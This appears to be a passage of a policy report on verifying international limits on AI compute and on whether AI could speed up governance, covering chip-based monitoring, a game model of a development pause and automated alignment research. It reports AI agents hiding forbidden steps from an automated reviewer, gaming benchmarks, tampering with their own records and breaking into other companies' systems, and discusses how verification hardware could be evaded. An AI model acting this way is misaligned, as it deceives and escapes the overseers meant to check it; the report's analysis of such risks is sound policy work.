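Signed records would show what the chips did. They rely on secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could record which code and data produced each model and sign the record with a key that the chip's owner cannot read. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing each other the data. Some leading chips already have a version of it, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests.

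Chips could go further and refuse to run work that breaks the rules, or slow down unless an inspector regularly renewed their licence. This would make a hidden data centre useless. But a government that controlled the licences could also cripple a rival's computers, so some proposals require several parties to approve any such action.

Another approach limits the links between chips. Training a large model usually takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Under a "fixed set" policy, each chip could exchange data at high speed only with a small, permanent group of others, so an owner could not combine many groups into one large training cluster. Harack and colleagues, who discuss such policies, also assume that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that happens, slow links between groups would no longer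 prevent large training runs.

Monitors outside the chip don't depend on the chip to report accurately. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure things like power use. Inspectors would then rerun random parts of the reported work on computers they trust and compare the results. If the reported work should have taken only half the electricity that the data centre used, the company would have to explain the other half.

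### How ready the methods are

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their estimates for particular methods vary widely:

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | Immediate, with access to the sites | Can miss hidden sites |
| Signed records from existing chips | Features exist on some leading chips, so the rollout could be fast | Weak security |
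| New security features or link limits in chips | Several years before enough new chips are in use | Owners cannot add them to old chips |
| Taps and sensors outside the chip | Perhaps only several months to design, build and deploy | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Little preparation | Depends on how many people know and are willing to talk |

Baker and colleagues give fewer dates and sound more cautious. They expect that people could get around all the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. Their paper draws on 18 expert interviews, and RAND published it before formal peer review.

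The estimate of several months for outside monitors looks optimistic. Precise checks might need a device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One device per rack of computers would be cheaper but less accurate. Harack and colleagues acknowledge many unanswered questions about the difficulty, cost and time of installing network devices on a large scale.

More recent accounts suggest that the field is still building its first working systems. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum viable product, which consists of devices added to existing data centres and a separate cluster that checks the results. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, developers are still working on network taps and power monitors. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building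 test facilities and a fully verifiable data centre.

In Chan and colleagues' worked example, software progress reaches ten times today's pace about 17 months after full automation. If a government started a five-year programme only after seeing this acceleration, it would finish years too late. Even installing outside monitors quickly would require finished designs, a factory ready to build the monitors and permission to enter the data centres.

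### When the limit goes out of date

A monitor could correctly certify that a company stayed below a compute limit even if better algorithms had made the limit almost meaningless. Baker and colleagues study how to verify a technical rule and leave it to others to work out whether the rule achieves its purpose.

The usual reply is that counting chips does not depend on algorithms. After an algorithmic breakthrough, monitors can still count a data centre's chips and measure how heavily they are used. Governments would need to change the threshold in the rule, but not the monitoring devices. Much of the equipment could serve many different rules, because most of the work is identifying which models, data and code a company used. If the company kept those files, inspectors could test older models against a new rule.

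This reply works well for signed records but less well for limits built into the hardware. Suppose a fixed-set policy lets 1,000 Nvidia A100s work together. At the speeds Heim and Koessler give, the group would need about ten years for a run of 10^26 operations. If three years of software progress made training 256 times as efficient, the same group could produce an equally capable model in about two weeks. Shrinking the groups would require physically changing the chips or the equipment around them.

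Changing a compute threshold also requires a political decision, and governments have been slow to make such changes. Testing what a model can do would avoid some of that delay, because a rule against helping to make biological weapons has no compute threshold to update. But developers don't yet have reliable tests for many dangerous abilities, so even a perfect monitor would only confirm that a company had run an imperfect test. Better monitors would therefore not fix out-of-date limits, which are mainly a problem for the people who write the rules.

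### When the forbidden work needs few chips

Violations that become too small to notice are a harder problem. The margin of error matters most for sensors outside the chips, because they measure a chip's activity indirectly, through signals such as its power use.

Suppose the sensors at a data centre with 100,000 A100s cannot detect whether 2% of the chips, or 2,000 of them, are doing unreported work. With today's methods, those 2,000 chips would need about five years for a run of 10^26 operations, so inspectors could reasonably ignore them. After a 256-fold gain in efficiency, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about a week. The sensors would be as accurate as before, but their margin of error could now hide an entire training run.

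Adding more sensors would help only for a while. Baker and colleagues expect outside monitors to be most useful early in an agreement, when governments can tolerate a small amount of unreported computing. Signed records from the chips could leave a much smaller margin of error, and network taps that captured all the traffic between chips might also catch small-scale work, but these methods need redesigned hardware. Faster research would shorten the period in which rough monitoring was good enough, leaving less time to build the more precise methods.

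Better monitoring inside known data centres would not help with chips elsewhere. Harack and colleagues note that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Exempting weaker hardware would make an agreement much easier to carry out, but the exempt machines would become more useful for training as algorithms improved. Including that hardware would bring gamers, universities and small companies under an arms-control agreement.

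Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement can permanently prevent everyone from reaching a given level of capability. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced developers, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could limit chip production or restrict expensive experiments on algorithms. Both measures would be costly but would slow the trend that makes violations easier to hide.

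An agreement that restricted automated research would slow that trend too. Millions of automated researchers would need a lot of computing power, so a large research programme might be easier to detect than the small training run it eventually made possible. But inspectors would have to catch the research early, because they could not undo the discovery of an efficient method.

### When AI finds flaws in the hardware

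Security features in chips have a poor record even without advanced AI looking for flaws. Baker and colleagues describe cases in which individual researchers with little money bypassed leading companies' protections. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for Confidential Computing and related protections. Chipmakers also have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security, and few invite leading outside experts to attack their products before release.

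AI systems could find such flaws much faster. GPT-6 Astra's Critical cyber rating and the Hugging Face agents' attempt to tamper with their own records make it unsafe to assume that a chip design will stay secure for as long as the chips are in use, though they do not show that AI can defeat AI chips' security.

Fixing a flaw in a chip can take much longer than finding it. Engineers can fix some flaws by updating the firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, but they usually cannot fix a flaw in the physical design once the chip is made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The owners would also have to wait for factories to produce the new chips.

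Rapid growth in chip production would reduce the problem of flawed chips but not remove it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that world AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. At that rate, if every new chip were secure, the flawed ones would provide about 30% of the total after a year and 9% after two. But they would be as powerful as before, and better algorithms would make them more useful to anyone trying to cheat. Governments would still need to destroy them or keep them at closely inspected sites.

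Firmware updates are only a partial defence against newly found flaws. They can reach chips all over the world quickly, but some firmware can't be changed, and rival governments would have to examine every update in case it added a hidden function. If each examination took a month and AI systems found a new flaw every week, the updates would never catch up.

AI could also help the defence by finding flaws before a chip goes into production. This would be especially useful because flaws corrected at the design stage never reach the millions of finished chips. It would not necessarily favour the inspectors, though, because a government that discovers a way to cheat has a reason to keep quiet, whereas a software company usually wants to fix flaws in its own product. Large rewards for reporting flaws, and testing by experts from both sides, would reduce the cheating government's advantage.

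Devices outside the chip are easier to defend. They don't need the speed of an AI chip, so engineers can keep them simple, publish their designs and build them in older factories. If someone finds a flaw, the owner can replace the device and keep the chip, which is cheaper than replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues also recommend using several independent methods, so that an attacker who defeats the signed records still has to get past the sensors and the inspectors.

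Using several verification methods offers less protection if a government can use AI to look for flaws in all of them at once. Finding those flaws has usually required different expertise for each method, but a large automated workforce could supply all of it. There would also be fewer potential whistleblowers, because a secret project run mostly by AI could involve far fewer people than the 287 contributors credited for GPT-4 or the 1,254 credited for Google's Gemini. The project would still need people to build and maintain its data centre.

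### A test case: Plan A

The most detailed proposal that relies on this kind of verification is Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, released in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* introduces it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China delay it until 2040.

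In Plan A, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its chips, inspectors count them and audit the data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Research is open to both sides. Semafor reported criticism from people who want faster AI development and don't believe that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

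Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, say verification would be feasible and fairly cheap. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The first set of verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. They also write that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That argument is strong until 2035, while the open projects are still advancing, but during the pause a secret project would only need to pass rivals that had stopped.

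### How a pause could run out of time

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, tests agreements like Plan A by asking how much time each country would have to respond if the other secretly resumed development. In his main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes about 10.6% of the gap each month. When the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap narrows, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

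If both countries pause, the gap between their best models stays the same. But they keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that began later in the pause would therefore start with more chips and close the gap sooner. After two years, the time the trailing country needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.74. An observer comparing the two countries' best models would not see this change.

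A shorter catch-up time requires more intensive monitoring, because detecting secret development helps only if it happens before the follower has caught up. Gan assigns each government a payoff for each outcome. If both pause, each gets 2.5. A government that secretly advances gets 3.2 if nobody detects it in time. If the other government detects it in time, development restarts and both get 1.0, the same as if they had raced from the beginning.

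Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time is about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. If monitoring detects violations at a rate of m per month and the response window is w months, the chance of detection is:

1 − e^(−m × w)

To reach 32%, the monthly detection rate (m) times the window in months (w) has to be about 0.383. With a 12-month window, a rate of about 0.032 per month is enough, and a shorter window requires a higher rate.

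Monitoring reduces each government's payoff by 27 units for each unit of the monitoring rate, m. Each gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 per month. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or 6.89 months when calculated with the unrounded rate. Gan calls this the critical window.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Detections needed per month | Cost to each country | Gain from cooperating |
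|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still do their job, but enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth, so neither government would want to pay for it.

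Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months, so on these numbers it would fail after less than a third of that time. The result depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and the speed of the response:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
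| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never works |

If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window falls to 3.45 months. At month 31.8 of the 36-month pause in Gan's example, the time left equals the follower's catch-up time. After that, the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up, so the calculation ends there with the agreement still intact. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.79 months but have only 12 on the first day.

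These results suggest that an agreement may depend on cheap, reliable verification hardware, and they show how a flaw in that hardware could end the agreement without any proof of cheating. If inspectors had to replace compromised devices with teams of people, the cost might double, and the agreement would no longer be worth it to either government.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the example as illustrative, and most of its inputs are assumptions. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan also assumes how computing power grows and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. Gan says no evidence guides the estimates of how much governments value survival and control, which determine the payoffs. Gan chose the monitoring cost of 27 and the 12-month window in which the follower could respond to cheating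 by the leader. If that window shrank too, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

The example also pauses development earlier than Plan A does, at a stage when AI can automate programming but does not yet match top experts in every field. Gan's dates are therefore not a forecast of how long Plan A would last.

A more basic assumption is that a follower gains something valuable as soon as it passes the paused leader. In Gan's calculations, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake a leader that waited out the full 36 months. The leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The follower's lead would not be decisive if only reaching that final stage mattered, but it might be if a temporary lead in cyber attacks could do lasting damage.

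Other assumptions make the agreement look easier than it would be. Inspectors in the example never raise a false alarm. Deterrence also requires only a 32% chance of catching a violation in time, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times out of three. Many governments would find that risk hard to accept when the loser might never recover. A rival that wanted to catch nine violations in ten would need about six times as much monitoring on the first day, at a cost of roughly 5.2 against a gain of 1.5.

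The catch-up times also suggest that a secret project could be quite small. In the main example, the follower's own research is equivalent to what 1.7% of the leader's computing power could achieve, because it learns most of the rest from the leader. With 1%, its own research would run about a quarter slower, and Gan finds that a slowdown of that size lengthens the catch-up time only from 12 months to 13.5. So even if governments could account for 99% of the relevant chips, the remaining 1% might be enough for a slow breakout if the secret project could still learn from the leader's work. Plan A's open research might make that learning easier.

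The window shrinks because the number of chips grows, so it would shrink even if nobody discovered a better algorithm during the pause. It would shrink faster if new methods reached a secret project. An agreement that froze the number of chips would remove the main cause, but governments would probably resist it because the same chips serve customers and run safety research.

Gan's alternatives include restarting development earlier and tightening the detection standard during the pause. A monitoring system that took up to ten months to find violations would be fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later, when the follower could catch up in 8.61 months. Negotiators would therefore have to require faster detection in the original agreement, before they knew whether inspectors could achieve it.

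## Whether AI could speed up governance too

Governments can use AI too. If AI lets a company do years of research in months, it might also help officials spot a new danger, write a rule and check that companies follow it. Rules could then change almost as fast as their targets, and the counter-argument would be much weaker.

### How much of the process AI could shorten

An international rule goes through several steps, and AI would shorten some much more than others:

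| Step | Work that AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a change | Searching test results, incident reports and company filings | Getting companies to reveal what they use internally |
| Assessing it | Running tests and experiments | Building tests for new dangers and agreeing how much risk to accept |
| Drafting | Writing text and finding conflicts with existing law | Consulting the people whom the rule affects |
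| Negotiating | Suggesting compromises | Building trust and getting each government's approval |
| Deciding | Preparing briefings and forecasts | Votes, ratification and periods for objections |
| Enforcing | Reading reports and monitoring systems | Hearings, appeals and access to sites |

Suppose a new rule takes 24 months, and AI does half of that work ten times as fast. Those 12 months shrink to 1.2, the other 12 stay the same, and the rule takes 13.2 months. Even if AI did its half instantly, the rule would still take 12 months. Amdahl's law limits governments just as it limits a company whose staff still do part of the research.

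The 12 months that AI cannot shorten are the time it takes for legislators to vote, companies to get the hearing they have a right to, and rival governments to get evidence that the others will keep their word. Politicians could skip some of these steps, but people and states might then refuse to accept the rule.

In this example, governance becomes about 1.8 times as fast. That would roughly match the doubling in speed that METR estimates for Anthropic but fall far short of a tenfold acceleration. At ten times today's pace, AI would make 11 years' worth of progress in 13.2 months. To keep up, governments would have to finish the whole process in 2.4 months, leaving 1.2 months for everything that now takes 12.

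Forethought calls this problem asymmetric acceleration and illustrates it with the Cuban missile crisis. At ten times the speed, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

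### Testing and repairing AI models

AI is likely to help most with assessment, because testing a model resembles AI research. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether AI could help alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, as much as it helps the people building stronger models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten known problems in small models in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

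For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. Another copy of Claude read the code beforehand and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.

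According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with AI safety experience to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. Their proposals covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents found better methods for all seven after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

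The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The agents' figure averages the final results of several runs, one of which included more than 150 attempts, while the human figure averages one proposal from each of six people. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people could choose the benchmarks, let AI search for promising methods and then refine the results.

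A regulator could use such agents to find out within days whether a known fault had an inexpensive remedy, and then require companies to apply it. New dangers would be harder to address this way because the agents need several good benchmarks. Methods they optimised for a single benchmark did not work well elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that some faults are too rare or too recent for anyone to have built a test for them.

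Automated assessment could also give false assurance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research depends on vague questions whose answers are hard to check. AI systems might repeat the same mistake without people or other AIs noticing, and a company could become confident in an unsafe model even if no AI had tried to deceive anyone. In their March paper, Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure.

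### Reaching agreement

Public consultation can be extremely slow. The United States took 20 years to change how it allocated donated kidneys, though doctors and patient groups widely praised the result. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, use this example to ask whether AI could make consultation both thorough and quick.

Their main evidence is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes to choose a statement. The group then criticises that statement, and the system revises it.

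*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 people in the UK took part in a study of AI mediation. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, and disagreement fell in groups with AI mediation but not in groups without a mediator. The researchers found similar results in a sample that reflected the British population.

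The AI sped up the mediator's work much more than the discussion as a whole. It wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes, but discussing one question still took about 15 minutes because people had to read, write and vote. If a human mediator had taken five minutes over each of the two statements, the discussion would have lasted about 25 minutes, so an instant mediator would make it about 1.7 times as fast. The larger benefit may be scale, since a government could run thousands of such discussions at once.

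Later work raises doubts about using such systems for real decisions. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* also describes an experiment in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise agreement may undermine deliberation, because Habermas himself did not make consensus the purpose of discussion.

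AI could save participants' time by standing in for them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website where each user's agent learns the user's views in an interview and then joins discussions alone, though the user can correct it afterwards. Opinions that agents wrote unaided were less diverse than opinions based on an interview about the topic, averaging 0.745 on a measure of how similar two texts are, compared with 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. The comparison is rough because the interview group contained only 33 opinions, but it suggests that agents partly replace their users' views with the model's default ones, which would defeat the purpose of consulting people.

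These experiments also differ greatly from diplomacy. The participants were members of the public giving their honest opinions, and nothing they agreed to would bind them. Diplomats represent governments that hide how far they would compromise, and may have reasons to mislead each other. An AI mediator could help them agree on wording, but it could not make a government believe that a rival would stop training models.

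### Checking compliance

Companies spend a lot of time proving that they follow the law. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI to take over much of this work. An AI system could test a company's models, compile the results into a public report, watch for safety incidents and notify the regulator. The legal scholar Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, goes further and predicts that AI will bring the cost of compliance close to zero.

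O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as paperwork, from substantive ones, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. They expect the substantive costs, which are larger, to remain. For example, AI can fill in a form about a safety test much more easily than it can make a dangerous model pass the test.

Cheaper compliance could still help governments act earlier. O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", which would let legislators pass a rule now but bring it into force only when AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. Small companies would avoid a heavy burden in the meantime. But for rules about automated research, the trigger might come too late, because AI that can handle complicated compliance work may arrive at about the same time as AI that can do most research.

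Most compliance work has not yet changed this much. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) describes earlier methods as highly manual and proposes automated compliance with AI law as a new field of research. But AI companies already use AI to audit their models. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, for instance, an automated tool called Petri tried to provoke the bad behaviour again in conversations of up to five turns with the repaired models.

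Faster reports don't help much if nobody acts on them. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* notes that companies commonly send regulators inaccurate or outdated data, and that many agencies lack the resources to pursue them. If companies automated their reporting but agencies did not automate their checking, officials would just have more to read. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore want regulators to automate their work too.

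Government has plenty of paperwork that could be shortened. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 estimate that an American environmental impact statement, which federal agencies must prepare before major projects, took 1,675 days on average, or more than four and a half years. The estimate doesn't separate the time officials spent writing from the time they spent waiting for other people, so we can't use it to work out how much time AI would save.

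### Governments as slow adopters

Even where AI could do the work, governments may not use it in time. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) found that the US federal government was falling behind private companies in adopting AI. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals reported using it less than most Americans did. The Department of Defense held 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, so the civilian agencies that would write and enforce many AI rules were further behind than the federal government as a whole.

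Vaintrob attributes the delay to a shortage of technical staff, complicated purchasing rules, old computer systems, legal requirements and weak incentives. Officials who try a new tool take a risk and gain little if it works. Government data is also often sensitive, scattered or still on paper, which makes AI harder to introduce than other technology.

Federal adoption has since accelerated, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that it remains concentrated in a few large agencies. Faster adoption may not close the gap if AI also improves faster. At ten times today's pace, a six-month lag would amount to five years of today's progress.

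AI companies will probably always have better models than their regulators, because they use new models internally before releasing them. During a rapid acceleration, a company might defend itself with a model that no official had used. Governments could demand earlier access, but they would still need secure computers and trained staff to use it.

Weaker models can still do some useful work on stronger ones. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 could train the stronger model directly, and the faults to look for were already known. A regulator with an older model might have neither advantage, especially if the developer was hiding something.

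Waiting also makes agencies more likely to adopt AI badly. Vaintrob warns that a crisis could push them to automate quickly, with little time for testing or security. They would also have fewer suppliers to choose from if AI development had concentrated in a few companies. Vaintrob recommends starting with low-risk uses now, so that officials learn how to judge the tools before they depend on them.

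### Whether anyone could trust an AI inspector

An AI inspector would have to satisfy both the government that used it and the company or country under inspection. Today's strongest models come from the companies that regulators would inspect, and most of those companies are American. A regulator that used a company's model to inspect that company could not easily tell whether the model had overlooked a violation. China would have reason to doubt an inspector based on an American model.

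An AI inspector can be unreliable even if nobody has planted a hidden instruction in it. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem and note that recent models have become harder to oversee. Anthropic admitted in September 2026 that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of severe misalignment in its models.

Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the automated alignment researchers' work, which they checked with a copy of Claude Opus 4.8. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a lucky score. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 usually reveals such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might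 not.

Mathematical proofs could replace some of this trust. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes auditing AI systems with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The regulator would not have to assume the company was honest, but it would still have to trust the cryptography, the link between the proof and the files it describes, and the computer running the checks. A valid proof would also be of little use if the regulator had asked for the wrong test.

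For an international agreement, each government could run its own AI inspector on the same records and leave disagreements to human experts. That would be slower than a single shared system, but neither side would have to rely on the other's model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* emphasises that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for verification technology that is not yet feasible. Human inspectors may be easier to trust, but AI cannot speed up their travel tenfold.

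### One company, many governments

A company can speed up its research on its own. Its executives can start using a new model the day it finishes training and stop if it disappoints. Governments have to reach agreement before they act, so if four of five treaty members use AI to prepare their positions in a week but the fifth needs a year to consult its parliament, the treaty takes at least a year.

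AI could also add to the work of governance. Chan and colleagues point out in their March paper that automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions for people to review. Vaintrob expects companies to use AI in lobbying too. If a company could send a ministry a thousand detailed objections overnight, officials would need AI to read them, and courts might have to decide whether the officials had read them properly.

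On the other hand, AI agents leave much fuller records than people do. The March paper suggests that a company could watch its agents continuously, which would be impractical and unacceptable with human staff. An inspector with access to those records might learn more about an automated laboratory than about an ordinary one if the records were genuine, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with theirs.

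A visible acceleration might also make politicians act sooner. Chan and colleagues think it could lead to reforms that would otherwise wait, but they warn of hasty rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Political urgency can shorten the 12 months in the earlier example much more than AI can, but legislators may have to approve something few have had time to understand.

### Giving consent in advance

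Governments could save the most time by doing slow policy work in advance. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues argue that normal policymaking could not keep up with an intelligence explosion, so governments should prepare measures beforehand and activate them when the evidence justifies it. They recommend emergency plans for mass job losses, international instability and loss of control over AI, along with war games to practise responding.

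In the 24-month example, suppose governments did nine of the 12 months of slow work in advance. Legislators could vote beforehand on what powers officials would have, and companies could raise their objections to the procedure. Officials would then need three months for the remaining decisions and 1.2 months for the work that AI speeds up, or 4.2 months in total. At ten times today's pace, AI would still make three and a half years' worth of progress in that time, compared with 11 years' worth under the slower procedure.

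Delegated powers are the usual legal means of doing this. A legislature authorizes a minister or agency to act within set limits, so that legislators do not have to vote each time. The European Commission's power to change the AI Act's compute threshold is an example, though disagreement among governments has helped delay its use. Legislators who delegate a decision without settling such a disagreement only pass the disagreement on to officials.

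Delegation also gives a few officials power that others may fear. A broad emergency power would be easier to misuse, but a narrow one might not cover the danger that appears. Legislators could limit the risk by making emergency orders expire unless the legislature votes to renew them. Officials could then act first and hear from the public while the order was in force.

Governments can prepare people as well as laws. Vaintrob proposes teams of AI experts who could join agencies at short notice, and guidance written in advance on the mistakes to avoid. Chan and colleagues suggest placing outside auditors inside AI companies, as America's nuclear regulator does at power plants. An auditor who already knew the staff and systems could notice a sudden acceleration much sooner than an official who had to request records and wait for the company's lawyers to reply.

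## Rules built for AI that changes within months

Approving powers in advance saves time only if legislators also decide what will trigger those powers and what officials may then restrict. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 use triggers that might still make sense if AI changed within months. One way to test a trigger is to ask whether anyone would measure the change in time to act on it if research ran at ten times today's pace.

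### Duties attached to company finances

In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Better algorithms would weaken the compute threshold, as they weaken any compute threshold. The revenue threshold should last longer, since a company with millions of paying customers doesn't lose them when training gets cheaper.

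A revenue threshold can still miss important companies. One that first passed $500 million in February 2027 would not face the heavier duties until January 2028. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, those eleven months would bring about nine years' worth of progress at the current pace. A company that kept its best models for its own research might earn too little to reach the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 proposal, which counts yearly spending on AI research or compute, would cover that company, because running automated researchers requires spending on chips.

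Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) lists what the state's new law requires of companies. They must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year. No American law had required this before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

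The incident deadlines would still work fairly well if AI progress sped up. At ten times today's pace, 72 hours would bring as much progress as a month does now. But a yearly audit would cover ten years' worth, so the auditor would mostly examine models that the company had already replaced. The fines are also small. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is 0.2% and 0.6% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the heavier duties.

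A law could instead require an audit before each major new model goes into internal use, so that audits became more frequent as research sped up. But a company that now needs one audit a year would then need one every five weeks. Either waiting for auditors would slow the research, or the auditors would have to check much less in each audit.

Goemans and colleagues point out other limits of rules for whole organisations. Such rules can make a company review every way of getting more out of a model, including longer reasoning and better surrounding software. But the rules work poorly for open-weight models, where nobody is clearly responsible for what happens after release. Licences can also protect established companies from competitors, and internal safety procedures can turn into paperwork. A small group that improved a downloaded model would not have the revenue or research budget to count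 as a frontier developer.

### Auditors inside companies

In their September paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments monitor AI research as well as the companies doing it. Policymakers could consider requiring standard reports on what is holding the research back, how much of it AI does and how fast algorithms are improving. Companies would also report how they decide to give wider access to AI systems that do research, who oversees those systems and what has gone wrong.

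American law requires little of this. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had broken into other companies' systems. In August 2026 they listed several federal bills that would go further. The AI Incident Reporting Act, for example, would require reports on an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could substantially speed up AI research.

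Reports would still arrive too slowly if progress accelerated rapidly. At ten times today's pace, a quarterly report would cover progress that now takes two and a half years. Chan and colleagues also recommend resident auditors, who might notice an acceleration within days.

Noticing that AI progress had sped up would not slow it down. One restriction that Chan and colleagues suggest is a limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Suppose a law allowed a company to make a year's worth of progress, at today's pace, every six months. A company moving ten times as fast as today would use up its allowance in about five weeks and then have to wait nearly five months. On average, it could move only twice as fast as today, however good its automated researchers were.

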